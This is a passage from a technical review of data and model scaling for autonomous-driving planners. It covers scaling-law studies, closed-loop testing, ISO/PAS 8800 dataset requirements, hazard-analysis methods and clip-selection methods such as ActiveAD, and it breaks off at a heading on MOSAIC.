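The gains are also small. The model's final error was 0.912 metres three seconds ahead, so a 1% improvement reduces it by about nine millimetres. At the rate Tesla reports, its fleet drives 273,000 hours in about an hour and a half, so a company of that size would spend its budget on selecting, processing and training on data rather than collecting it.

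Naumann and colleagues also tested a larger network, replacing the part that reads the images with one about twice the size, which raised the whole model from 18.4 to 31.5 million weights. The larger model needed only about 3,000 hours of driving data to match the smaller model's error at 8,192 hours, and only 1,815 hours to match it on lane changes. The larger network therefore saves about 5,200 hours of driving, or about $520,000 at $100 an hour. A team that has 3,000 hours and can train and run the larger network for less than $520,000 should enlarge the network before collecting more data.

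Average error can also hide the benefit of a purchase. Nearly 92% of the team's data was lane keeping. Adding left and right cameras left the overall error about the same but improved lane changes and turns by 4 to 5%. Anyone budgeting by the overall error would have rejected the cameras.

Naumann and colleagues tested their models in closed loop, using a simulator with two motorway scenarios and little traffic. The average distance driven before the car left the road improved with up to 256 hours of training data, then stayed at about a kilometre. Larger planning layers did not increase it, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. The team attributes this to covariate shift, in which the car drifts into unfamiliar positions, and proposes adding examples of recovery or training the planner in closed loop. More hours of ordinary driving would not provide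 either of these.

### Growing the model faster than the data

Baniodeh and colleagues asked how to divide a training budget. They wrote the loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to what road users actually did, as:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Neither a larger model nor more data can remove E. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as training examples are added. With N fixed, more data can reduce only the third term. On this reading, the floor in NVIDIA's curve would combine E with the limits of a small network.

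"Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning" reports results from 84 models trained at seven levels of compute. At each level, a small model can train on many examples or a large one on few, and the best result lies between the extremes. As compute (C) rises, the best model size grows as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The exponent for model size is about 1.4 times the exponent for examples, and the paper's "1.5x as fast" is a rounding of this ratio.

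This counts against a data-first rule. If the team kept its model and used all the new compute for more examples, it would move steadily further from the best split between model size and data. Even at the edges of the stated error ranges, the exponent for model size (at least 0.55) is higher than the exponent for data (at most 0.50).

However, at the same compute, the best driving model in the study was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so driving starts from a much more data-heavy split, even though the model's size then grows faster. The study's budget also covers only compute, so a team that must pay for each new hour of driving should lean further towards the model than these exponents suggest, and a team with years of unused recordings should lean further towards data. D is the number of examples processed in training, many of them overlapping windows from the same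 30-second recording, so its exponent does not translate directly into miles to drive.

Some of the data may also cost less than expected, because every recording shows other vehicles driving. When the team trained models only on the other road users, ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of the recording car's own driving. The observations all came from Waymo's cars, so footage from other sources might be worth less.

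### Why closed-loop results disagree

In Waymo's study, closed-loop failures fell as training compute rose. The planner drove for 30 seconds among simulated road users, and a drive failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Both progress conditions judge the car by its resemblance to the human, as do imitation training and open-loop tests, so some of the agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results comes from the definition of failure. NVIDIA's measure, distance driven before leaving the road, tests drift more directly.

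The two planners also took different inputs. Waymo's received positions and road lines, which a simulator can supply in much the same form as on the road. NVIDIA's trained on real camera images and then drove on rendered ones. Waymo's planner also sampled 128 possible paths at every step and chose one close to the others, after an adjustment for progress, while NVIDIA's produced a single path.

Baniodeh and colleagues also stress that they changed only the scale of one design, while earlier studies that found little link between open-loop and closed-loop results had compared planners of different designs. Cao and colleagues, for example, compared 83 planners of different designs. Both findings can be true, because a lower open-loop error can go with safer driving within one family of models but be a poor guide to safety across families. A team that has checked the link in closed loop can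 use open-loop error to compare two sizes of its own planner, but should not use it to choose between designs.

The planner's design can also produce a plateau. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), researchers trained two kinds of planner on five datasets, each about twice the size of the last, and tested them in closed loop in the CARLA driving simulator. One planner gave a single best path, and the other was a diffusion planner, which turns random noise step by step into one of several plausible paths. The single-path planner did slightly better with little data, but its gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes, while the diffusion planner showed no sign of levelling off.

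A likely reason is that people handle the same scene differently. If half of them pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, a network trained to minimise its distance from all their paths tends towards the middle, where the van is. More recordings of both choices do not help. Zheng and colleagues describe their method as mean regression and list this as a limitation of their study, so their safety plateau may be partly specific to that kind of planner.

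### What extra imitation data taught a planner

Closed-loop scores do not show what a planner has learned about the traffic around it. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation planner on between 100 and 80,000 scenes from Waymo's public data and tested it in simulation on unseen scenes. It collided with other vehicles in 18.3% of drives after training on 100 scenes, and in 7.3% after training on either 5,000 or 80,000.

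They then used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the planner's own position one to four seconds ahead, as a square on an eight-by-eight grid, and another predicted the positions of other vehicles. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on the planner's raw input, so the difference in scores shows what the network itself had computed.

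The planner learned its own path early. One second ahead, the probe's advantage over the baseline was 0.085 after 100 scenes, 0.165 after 500 and 0.170 after 80,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. For other vehicles, the advantage rose from 0.020 to 0.070 after 10,000 scenes, then fell to 0.061 after 80,000. The probe's absolute scores were above 50% for the planner's own position and below 10% for other vehicles. These scores are not quite comparable, because the metric weights rarely and commonly occupied squares equally and other vehicles can be anywhere.

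More data helped the planner ignore distant vehicles. But the signal for the vehicle it was about to hit became clear only in the last second before a collision, too late to avoid it. When the researchers edited the planner's internal prediction of another vehicle, the planner's decoded plan changed as they intended in 36 of 59 cases, so the planner does use these predictions. Correcting a wrong prediction repaired the plan in 8 of 16 cases. The researchers read these plans from the network with a probe and did not drive them, so it is unknown whether the car would have avoided a crash.

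A planner trained by reinforcement learning on 10,000 of the scenes, with a billion steps of simulated practice, collided in 2.3% of drives and left the road in 3.4%. The imitation planner left the road in 6.5% of drives after training on 80,000 scenes, so here changing the training method reduced off-road driving more than using eight times as many recorded scenes. Some teams go further and train by self-play without human driving data. However, the imitation planner stayed at 1.4 million weights as its training data grew. Waymo's results suggest that a model of fixed size stops benefiting from more data sooner, so Jeon and colleagues can't rule out that a larger imitation planner would have kept improving.

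### Changing the data and the model together

A fair test of the claim varies both the amount of data and the model, as *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) does. The team trained six models on 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames of driving. Two were versions of TransFuser, an established planner design. The others were vision-language-action models, which start from a large network already trained on images and text from the internet. The team trained these with and without a "world model" objective, which requires the network to predict camera images as well. The table gives each model's average distance in metres from the human path over three seconds, in 100 difficult scenarios.

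| Model | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 50 million weights | 2.589 | 1.746 | 1.263 |
| TransFuser, 7 billion weights | 2.576 | 2.139 | 1.224 |
| Vision-language-action model A | 2.852 | 1.542 | 1.483 |
| Model A with image prediction | 2.748 | 1.599 | 1.056 |
| Vision-language-action model B | 3.152 | 1.420 | 1.105 |
| Model B with image prediction | 2.527 | 1.344 | 1.064 |

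Across the rows, a thousandfold increase in data cut every model's error by between 48% and 65%. Down the columns, the best model beat the worst by at most 37%. But for model A, the last hundredfold increase in data, from 700,000 to 70 million frames, cut the error by only 4%, while adding image prediction at 70 million frames cut it by 29%. Model B with image prediction did better on 700,000 frames than model A without it did on 70 million.

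Whether a change to the model helped also depended on the amount of data. Image prediction made model A slightly worse at 700,000 frames and much better at 70 million. The larger TransFuser, which has 140 times as many weights as the smaller one, was clearly worse at 700,000 frames and about 3% better at 70 million. The test is open-loop, has only 100 scenarios and gives one figure per model, so differences of a few percent may be noise, though the 29% difference is less likely to be.

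Li, Shang and colleagues found a similar reversal among decoders, the parts of the network that produce the path. On 103,000 frames, a decoder that outputs the whole path at once scored 88.4 on an earlier version of the EPDMS, compared with 85.3 for one that builds the path piece by piece. On the company's 70 million frames, the piece-by-piece decoder had lower error and 35% fewer collisions. The datasets and measures differ, but a team that relied only on the small experiment could well have chosen the wrong decoder.

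Other work fits this pattern:

- Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, varied both sides for Waymo's perception system. At a fixed compute budget, a smaller model on more examples beat a larger model on fewer. Yet with the same large dataset, a public detection score rose from 47.8 to 78.3 as the model grew from 25 to 483 million weights. Further training on 600,000 human-labelled recordings, about 1% as many as the automatically labelled ones, raised a mid-sized model from 71.5 to 75.7.
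- In *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), researchers found that more data improved small models of traffic motion, and that larger models paid off once there was enough data.
- In *DriveWAM* (2026), researchers held the number of training steps fixed and went from 4,000 to 20,000 to 100,000 clips. The planner kept improving, so variety helped even without extra training.
- In *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026), a model of 8 billion weights, trained further on junctions where every driver must stop, far outperformed NVIDIA's 34-billion-weight Alpamayo 2 Super at those junctions. With the same training data, models of 8 billion weights generally beat models of 2 billion.

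Spending on data therefore does not always reduce closed-loop failures more than spending on the model. Data have a large advantage when a planner has little data or when its failures cluster in situations it has rarely met. Once the error on ordinary driving has levelled off, a larger network or a better training objective can help more than a hundredfold increase in recordings. Some of the evidence for spending on the model, including NVIDIA's comparison of two network sizes, comes from open-loop tests, so it is weaker evidence about closed-loop failures. However, Jeon and colleagues found a closed-loop plateau where extra scenes brought no improvement, so the advantage of data does not hold from every starting point.

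### Pilot runs for a budget decision

Counting closed-loop failures by type can rule out some spending before any training run. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, for a closed-loop driving contest. Steering failures outnumbered front collisions by 2.5 to 3.8 times, so the team aimed its simulated training only at the steering path. The paper reports no clear gain from training longer and negative results for selecting data.

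After that count, a team can run a fairly small set of pilots:

1. Train the current planner three times with different random starting points, to see how far the closed-loop result moves by chance. In Jeon and colleagues' imitation runs on 40,000 scenes, the collision rate averaged 7.1% with a spread of 3.6 points. A single run could have shown almost anything.
2. Train the current model and one about 2.7 times as large, each on a quarter, half and all of the existing data. Waymo's exponents pair a doubling of data with roughly that growth in the model. Each smaller dataset should sit inside the next, as in NVIDIA's study, so that the runs differ in amount and not in which drives they happen to include.
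3. Keep the total amount of data fixed and double the share of the two or three worst situations. Measure the other situations as well, because the added clips displace something. Dimlioglu and colleagues go further and fit a separate scaling law to each kind of driving.
4. Fit the curve without the largest run, then check whether it predicts that run. In *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), researchers did this for a model that generates driving video. They saved copies of two smaller models partway through training, fitted a law in data and model size, and predicted the loss of a model with 1.2 billion weights to within 0.06%. NVIDIA's forecasts for planning were much further out, so a team should not assume that its own will be as good.
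5. Time the larger model on the computer that will be in the car. One version of DriveVLA-W0 took 118 milliseconds per decision on a data-centre processor, too slow for ten decisions a second, until the team added a small decoder that cut this to 74.

The results then point to a purchase:

| Closed-loop result | Where the money should go |
|---|---|
| Failures fall with each doubling of data, at about the same rate for both models | More data |
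| The current model levels off and the larger one keeps improving | The larger model, then more data for it |
| Both models level off overall, but the boosted situations improve and the others hold steady | Selection |
| Open-loop error falls in every run and failures do not | Recovery examples or closed-loop training, before any of the above |
| Differences are no larger than those between repeated runs | A larger test, before any purchase |

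In an invented example, a planner fails 200 of 1,000 test drives, and retraining it changes that number by about 5. The fitted curve predicts that 8,000 more hours of driving, at $800,000, would reduce failures to 188. The larger model costs $150,000 and reduces them to 176. Finding and labelling 5,000 clips of the situations the planner handles worst costs $60,000 and reduces them to 180. Each failure removed therefore costs about $67,000 with more driving, $6,000 with the larger model and $3,000 with the selected clips.

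The team should buy the clips first. The larger model may then no longer remove 24 failures, because the clips may already have fixed some of the same ones, and the most useful clips can differ between planners. The team should retrain on the new mix and compare model sizes again before paying for the larger model.

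## Writing down what the data must contain

A team that pays for selected clips has to specify which ones it needs. It can list the situations its planner handles worst if it only wants to raise an average score, but to argue that the car is safe, it needs requirements that start from what could hurt somebody and that a reviewer can check against the dataset. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), published in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, guides carmakers in writing these requirements. It extends ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a failed chip, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a detector that misses people in the dark.

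The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements. The document therefore focuses on principles for building a safety argument for each project, and engineers have to set the numerical values themselves.

### From a hazard to a list of images

In a worked example for the British Standards Institution (BSI), Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a stop-sign detector from hazard to dataset:

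1. The hazard is a car that drives past a stop sign. An analysis under ISO 26262 determines how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable.
2. Engineers turn that rate into a requirement on the detector, using the number of signs the car will pass, the camera's frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst braking distance. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
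3. They restate this as a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and how well the predicted boxes fit. The score must hold across the conditions in the operational design domain: four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
4. They derive requirements on the data and check the dataset against each one.

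| Requirement on the data | How the team checked it |
|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's own camera | The camera was a different one, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| Every sign is one used on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that the UK does not use |
| Each box encloses the whole sign, including any hidden part | The team trained its labellers and inspected random samples |
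| Each kind of sign has the same number of examples | The team merged rare wildlife signs into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs |
| The data include every viable combination of the listed conditions | The team found too little heavy rain and added synthetic images |

An auditor can follow this chain back from any requirement on the images to the hazard it guards against, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires this traceability. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) also lists weaknesses found in operation among the inputs from which ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving requirements.

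Some of the links are weak. A detector can meet the 95% figure by missing one frame in twenty of every stop sign, in which case the car probably stops every time, or by missing every frame of one sign in twenty, in which case the car drives past that sign. The conditions also multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, or roughly 1,200 per kind, so the images of an average sign could not cover every combination even once. Some combinations are impossible, but the requirement doesn't specify which. The German images also pass the UK requirement once the foreign signs are removed, although they show traffic driving on the right.

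The chain also needs a tolerable rate to start from, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the older standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already divided the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for each component. The paper argues that this assumption does not hold for Level 3 systems, which drive the car in limited conditions and require a person to take over when the system asks.

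### Six stages and nine properties

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset as something that engineers specify, build and test, much as they would a part of the car. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe its six stages. The authors work at the chipmaker Qualcomm and revised the paper in 2026. For a car that is to drive in towns at night, the stages might go like this:

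1. Requirements: the team decides that the data must include pedestrians on lit and unlit streets, and how many.
2. Design: it plans which cities and hours to record, what to simulate and which details to store with each clip.
3. Implementation: it records, cleans and labels the data.
4. Verification: it checks the result against the written requirements.
5. Validation: it checks whether the dataset is fit for its purpose. A set with the required 5,000 night-time pedestrians passes verification, but it should fail here if all of them are standing under street lamps.
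6. Maintenance: it updates the data as roads, vehicles and habits change.

Engineers write the requirements by going through nine properties that the dataset should have. The descriptions below are based on the evidence that Abbaspour and colleagues looked for for each property.

| Property | What it means | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels are close to the truth, and someone has measured how close | The box around a pedestrian includes dark trousers as well as a lit face |
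| Completeness | The data cover the whole operational design domain, with no missing details | A car that drives at night has night-time recordings |
| Correctness | The data correspond to the real thing they are meant to show | Simulated headlights light up a coat as real ones do |
| Independence | No information leaks between training and test data | Neighbouring frames of one video never sit on both sides |
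| Integrity | Storage and processing have not damaged the data | Compression has not erased the faint outline of a cyclist |
| Representativeness | The mix of data matches the mix the car will meet | Motorway clips do not crowd out the town driving the car will mostly do |
| Temporality | The data are recent enough, and the team tracks their age | Clips from before electric scooters became common get a review |
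| Traceability | Engineers can reconstruct where data came from and how they used them | A faulty label leads back to its clip, its labeller and the models trained on it |
| Verifiability | An objective check can settle whether the data comply | "At least 500 pedestrians on unlit roads" is countable, and "enough night data" is not |

Representativeness and completeness can conflict. A representative sample of night driving contains few pedestrians, but a complete dataset needs many. Separate requirements for training and test data help. Hawkins balances only the development data across kinds of sign. The verification data contain extra images of especially hard combinations, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

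Abbaspour and colleagues also rated well-known public datasets by the evidence in their documentation. The documentation for KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo dataset gives explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. It gives only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness, because it doesn't include measured label error or coverage targets. Since the ratings cover only what is documented, a dataset may be better than its rating, but a carmaker that trains on one of these datasets would have to supply the missing evidence itself.

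### Four ways to find missing night-time pedestrians

Suppose the training set for the night-driving car contains almost no pedestrians after dark. A requirement to include them exists only if somebody thinks of it, so ISO/PAS 8800 recommends a safety analysis of the dataset's requirements, design and implementation. Abbaspour and colleagues compare four established methods for this analysis.

In a hazard and operability study (**HAZOP**), a group works through each part of the dataset description in a structured discussion, applying guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For pedestrians at night, "no" points directly to a dataset that has none, "less" might lead someone to ask about unlit roads, and "wrong" to ask about pedestrians labelled as lamp posts. The group can do this before any recording begins, but the method is slow, gives no probabilities and depends on who takes part.

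**Fault tree analysis** works backwards from an accident to its possible causes, so it only covers accidents that someone has already identified. For example, a car might hit a pedestrian at night because the detector missed the person or because the planner expected the person to stop. The detector might have missed the person because the training set had few people in dark clothing or because oncoming headlights blinded the camera. Engineers can assign probabilities to the branches of the tree. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate radar brake fails to react to one in 100, both fail once in 100,000 encounters, provided the failures are independent.

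**FMEA**, failure mode and effects analysis, starts from the parts. Engineers take each step of the data process and ask how it could go wrong:

- The recording crews finish work at six in the evening.
- A filter that removes blurred images also deletes dark ones.
- Labellers overlook people in black coats.

The team then ranks the failures and fixes the worst. With FMEA, the team would probably find the blur filter, which they could easily miss when discussing the dataset's contents. But FMEA considers failures one at a time, so the team may miss harm caused by several together.

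**STPA** (system-theoretic process analysis) looks for commands that are unsafe in their context, even when every part works. The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example with four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and find scenarios that could cause them. In the night-driving case, a manager might extend the operational design domain from day to night while the data team is still collecting daytime data. Or drivers might distrust the car after dark and switch off automated driving, so the fleet sends back few night-time failures and the engineers conclude night driving is going well. STPA produces many such scenarios, and ranking them is hard.

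Abbaspour and colleagues recommend using all four methods together. However, they compare the methods only in general terms and don't apply any of them in their case study, so the paper has no evidence of how many gaps each would find in a real dataset.

### The 10,000-image requirement

The case study concerns semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of an image to a category such as road, car or pedestrian. It has three numerical requirements:

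- The real-world test set must have at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation sets must have at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. ("Validation set" here means images for tuning the model during development.)
- Pedestrians in the annotated samples must be no more than 70% occluded, meaning hidden behind something.

To test the 10,000-image rule, Abbaspour and colleagues group possible datasets so that all those in a group should give the same result, then try examples from each group. Fully annotated sets of 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 images pass, and sets of 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 fail. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fails. The last case is the most useful because counting files would not reveal the 1,500 unannotated images.

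The tests for the occlusion limit use values on either side of the boundary. Samples at 69.8%, 69.9% and 70.0% pass, and samples at 70.1% and 70.2% fail. A sample recorded at exactly 70.0% also fails if the measurement was wrong.

These requirements are clear, and a script can check most of them on every new version of the dataset. But useless images can satisfy the count. A camera in a parked car, recording ten images a second, collects 10,000 in under 17 minutes. If labellers annotate them all, the dataset meets the requirement without containing a single pedestrian at night. A better requirement would count separate encounters in stated conditions and at different places.

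Abbaspour and colleagues also do not derive the number 10,000 from a target failure rate. They say that reviewers should make sure it is statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but they show no calculation. For a test set, the size can be calculated. Suppose the detector may miss at most one night-time pedestrian in 1,000, and the team wants 95% confidence. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a miss would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 encounters. The required 2,200 test frames would therefore be too few even if each showed a different pedestrian, and at ten frames a second they amount to less than four minutes of video. No such formula gives the size of a training set, so teams have to estimate it from pilot runs on increasing amounts of data.

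The occlusion limit has a different fault, since a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet it. A child who steps out between parked cars is more than 70% hidden at first, and a test set without such children would make the detector look better than it is. Requiring a minimum number of pedestrians in each band of occlusion would avoid this, though some limit may be justified because labellers can't reliably outline a person who is almost completely hidden. The boundary tests also evaluate the checking software more than the data, since nobody can judge by eye whether a pedestrian is 69.9% or 70.1% hidden.

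### How SMIRK, AMLAS and other standards compare

SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in simulation, has a more detailed specification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) first considers the hazard of missing a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. The second hazard is braking for something that is not a pedestrian, because a car behind may hit the vehicle and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent it. The team therefore requires the detector to recognise pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and to reject objects that do not resemble its training data. It also sets numerical limits, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

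The team derived 20 data requirements from these. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, and no box may be more than 10% larger than necessary. A matrix links the data requirements to the detector requirements they support, but it omits one of the 20. The team then generated 4,928 simulated scenarios by combining eight human figures with different speeds, directions and distances.

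Writing both lists down lets readers compare them. One requirement covers pedestrians from standing still to running at 15 kilometres an hour, and SMIRK is supposed to brake for a person standing in the road. But the scenarios use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres a second, and none has a pedestrian standing still.

SMIRK's data specification does not require images of pedestrians at night, because its operational design domain is limited to daytime and clear weather. A narrow domain shortens the list of required data, but only if the system stays off outside it. At night, SMIRK's check for unfamiliar input might reject the camera image, in which case the car would not brake.

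The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. Hawkins, who helped write AMLAS, uses its four data criteria in the BSI example instead of the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. Its overview is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). Part 3 sets requirements for how an organisation manages data quality, and BSI's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adopts it for the UK.

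| Framework | What it requires of data | Night-time pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A dataset lifecycle, a safety analysis, and requirements that trace to the safety requirements | The analysis should find the gap |
| AMLAS | Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data, a written case that the requirements are sufficient, and verification data that developers cannot see | Completeness covers them if the car drives at night |
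| SMIRK | 20 specific requirements for one system | Outside its domain |
| ISO 21448 | Guidance on machine learning in an annex, within a wider search for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour | Darkness is a condition to identify and test |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | A system for managing and measuring data quality | The company has to set its own target |

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and dropped an earlier plan to replace it with a two-part PAS. On 7 October 2026 it registered the first two parts of a full international standard, ISO 8800. ISO plans to put vocabulary and concepts in the first part. The second, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, will contain general requirements for any kind of AI and leave the details of machine learning to later parts, so the rules on datasets may also come later. In June 2026 work also began on two technical reports, one on applying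 ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases and the other on *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

### Requirements for a planner's data

In all the worked examples so far, the network has to recognise something in an image. Abbaspour and colleagues name end-to-end driving as their main use case in the introduction, but the abstract names perception, and their numerical requirements all concern images and labels. A learned planner needs examples of driving. For the night-time pedestrian, its requirements might look like this, with invented numbers:

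| What the data must cover | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| Situations | 3,000 separate encounters with a pedestrian crossing an unlit road, at 500 or more places and at approach speeds from 20 to 50 kilometres an hour |
| Manoeuvres | At least 300 encounters each in which the driver slows early, stops completely or steers around the person |
| Conduct | No clip in which the driver passes a pedestrian closer than a stated distance |
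| Recoveries | 10,000 examples that start up to a metre from the lane centre, up to five degrees off course or too fast, each with a safe way back |

The conduct requirement extends an idea from *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), which proposed a written specification for datasets. Under it, engineers would check every pair of input and output against the system's intended function before training on it. For a detector, this means checking labels, but for imitation learning it means judging how people drove, which is harder because several ways to pass a pedestrian may be safe.

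Recoveries are scarce in recorded driving, so teams have to create them by altering images or training the planner in simulation. In simulation there may be no fixed dataset to inspect, because the planner's actions determine its next inputs.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. It applies the four AMLAS criteria to the simulator and the training process. For example, the simulator must reproduce real dynamics and cover the operating environment, and training must return to important situations often enough. Training, test and verification plans replace the datasets. An independent group writes the verification plan, and the developers cannot see it.

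Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in unsafe zones. The training plan places every object at random. The verification team ran 500 trials with random placement and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
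| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps per trip | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements on average but failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. The difference in reaching the goal could be due to chance, because 57.6% of 250 trials is only six successes short of the requirement, and the pass at 60.8% is also narrow. The time spent in unsafe zones is stronger evidence of a weakness. Even for the random starts, though, an average cannot show whether every trip stayed under 20 steps.

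The vehicle is small and simulated, and its requirements are far looser than a car's. The example still shows that a requirement on a planner's data can cover where practice runs start. Imrie and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward, which developers choose when designing the training, affects which situations the planner explores. A team therefore can't finish writing the data requirements before it chooses a training method. After the failed test, Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the three plans. An obvious addition would be a minimum share of practice runs that start close to an obstacle.

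## Choosing which recorded drives to train on

A written requirement sets a minimum, such as 3,000 encounters with pedestrians on unlit roads, and leaves the rest of the training set open. A large fleet could record enough to fill the rest many times over, so engineers have to choose which clips to use. They are limited both by how many clips people or programs can label and by how many the planner can train on in the time available. A method that eases one limit does not always ease the other.

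### Random, uncertain and unusual clips

Random selection gives every clip in the pool an equal chance of being chosen. It needs no model or labels, and it roughly keeps the pool's proportions. If nine in ten clips in the pool show lane keeping, about nine in ten of the chosen clips will too.

In uncertainty sampling, a form of active learning, engineers select the clips on which the planner's output is most uncertain. Dimlioglu and colleagues tested this with Hydra-MDP, a planner that assigns a probability p_k to each of 16,384 predefined paths. They measured uncertainty as the entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, averaged over a clip's frames. Entropy is 0 when one path has all the probability and about 9.7 when all paths are equally likely.

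Coreset selection picks a varied set of clips. The planner's internal layers turn each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips lie close together. The method repeatedly adds the clip whose nearest neighbour in the set is farthest away. Once the set contains a few hundred sunny motorway clips, another one has a close neighbour and gets low priority. A clip that looks odd only because mud covers the lens has no close neighbour, so the method would probably add it early.

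Dimlioglu and colleagues compared these methods with their own, MOSAIC, on OpenScene, a public dataset of about 120 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. They first trained the planner Hydra-MDP on 1,000 random ten-second clips, which gave an EPDMS of 72.0 on navtest. They then used each method to add clips from the other 31,539 and retrained the planner from scratch.

| Clips added | Random | Uncertainty | Coreset | MOSAIC |
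|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 77.4 |
| 1,000 | 75.8 | 71.1 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 4,000 | 80.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| 8,000 | 82.3 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 85.0 |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection at every size. For a while it did worse than adding no clips, and with 2,000 extra clips the score fell to 69.9. A likely reason is that entropy is high both when the planner lacks experience and when the scene allows several good paths, as in an empty car park. More recordings of car parks do not settle which path is right. NVIDIA's earlier success with uncertainty sampling was in object detection, where an image has a right answer. The formula for a scenario's value in the survey by Xu and colleagues adds points for uncertainty, which could do harm for a planner like this one.

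### Labelling only what the planner needs

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, aimed to save on labels. Boxes around vehicles and outlines of lanes are expensive, but a recording comes with the driver's path and speed for free, and the weather costs almost nothing to note. Their method, which the computer-vision conference CVPR published as *ActiveAD* in 2026, uses this free information to decide which scenes deserve labels. On the 700 training scenes of nuScenes it works like this:

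1. Group the scenes by weather and light, then by manoeuvre. Choose the first 10%, giving a group of n scenes a share proportional to √n. Night-time rain has only 13 scenes, and this rule takes 6 of them, where a proportional share would be 1 or 2. Within each group, pick scenes at regular intervals of speed.
2. Label the chosen scenes and train the planner on them.
3. Run the planner on the unlabelled scenes and add up three terms for each, all scaled from 0 to 1. Displacement error is the distance between the planned path and the human's. Soft collision adds e^(−d) at each moment, where d is the distance in metres to the nearest predicted road user, so a gap of 1 metre adds 0.37 and a gap of 5 metres less than 0.01. Agent uncertainty is the entropy of the planner's predictions for nearby vehicles.
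4. Label the 10% with the highest totals and retrain. Repeat once more, which brings the total to 30%.

| Training scenes for the planner VAD-Tiny | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 m | 0.25% |
| 30%, random | 0.78 m | 0.37% |
| 30%, coreset | 0.73 m | 0.54% |
| 30%, ActiveAD | 0.68 m | 0.21% |

All three terms helped. With displacement error alone, the collision rate at 30% was 0.35%. Adding soft collision cut it to 0.26%, and adding agent uncertainty cut it to 0.21%. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes a similar approach, using features from the planner's bird's-eye view of the road, and reports better planning than ActiveAD with fewer labels.

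Lu and colleagues conclude that more data does not necessarily help. Their tests support this only for open-loop planning, where a planner can score well by continuing its own motion, which it may learn from few labelled scenes. They also found that a planner trained on the chosen 30% was still far behind in perception and prediction, which open-loop tests can fail to show.

Coreset selection had the most collisions of any method here but came a close second to MOSAIC on OpenScene. The two results come from different planners, datasets and tests, so neither is enough to judge how good the method is.

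### MOSAIC, a schedule for collecting clips

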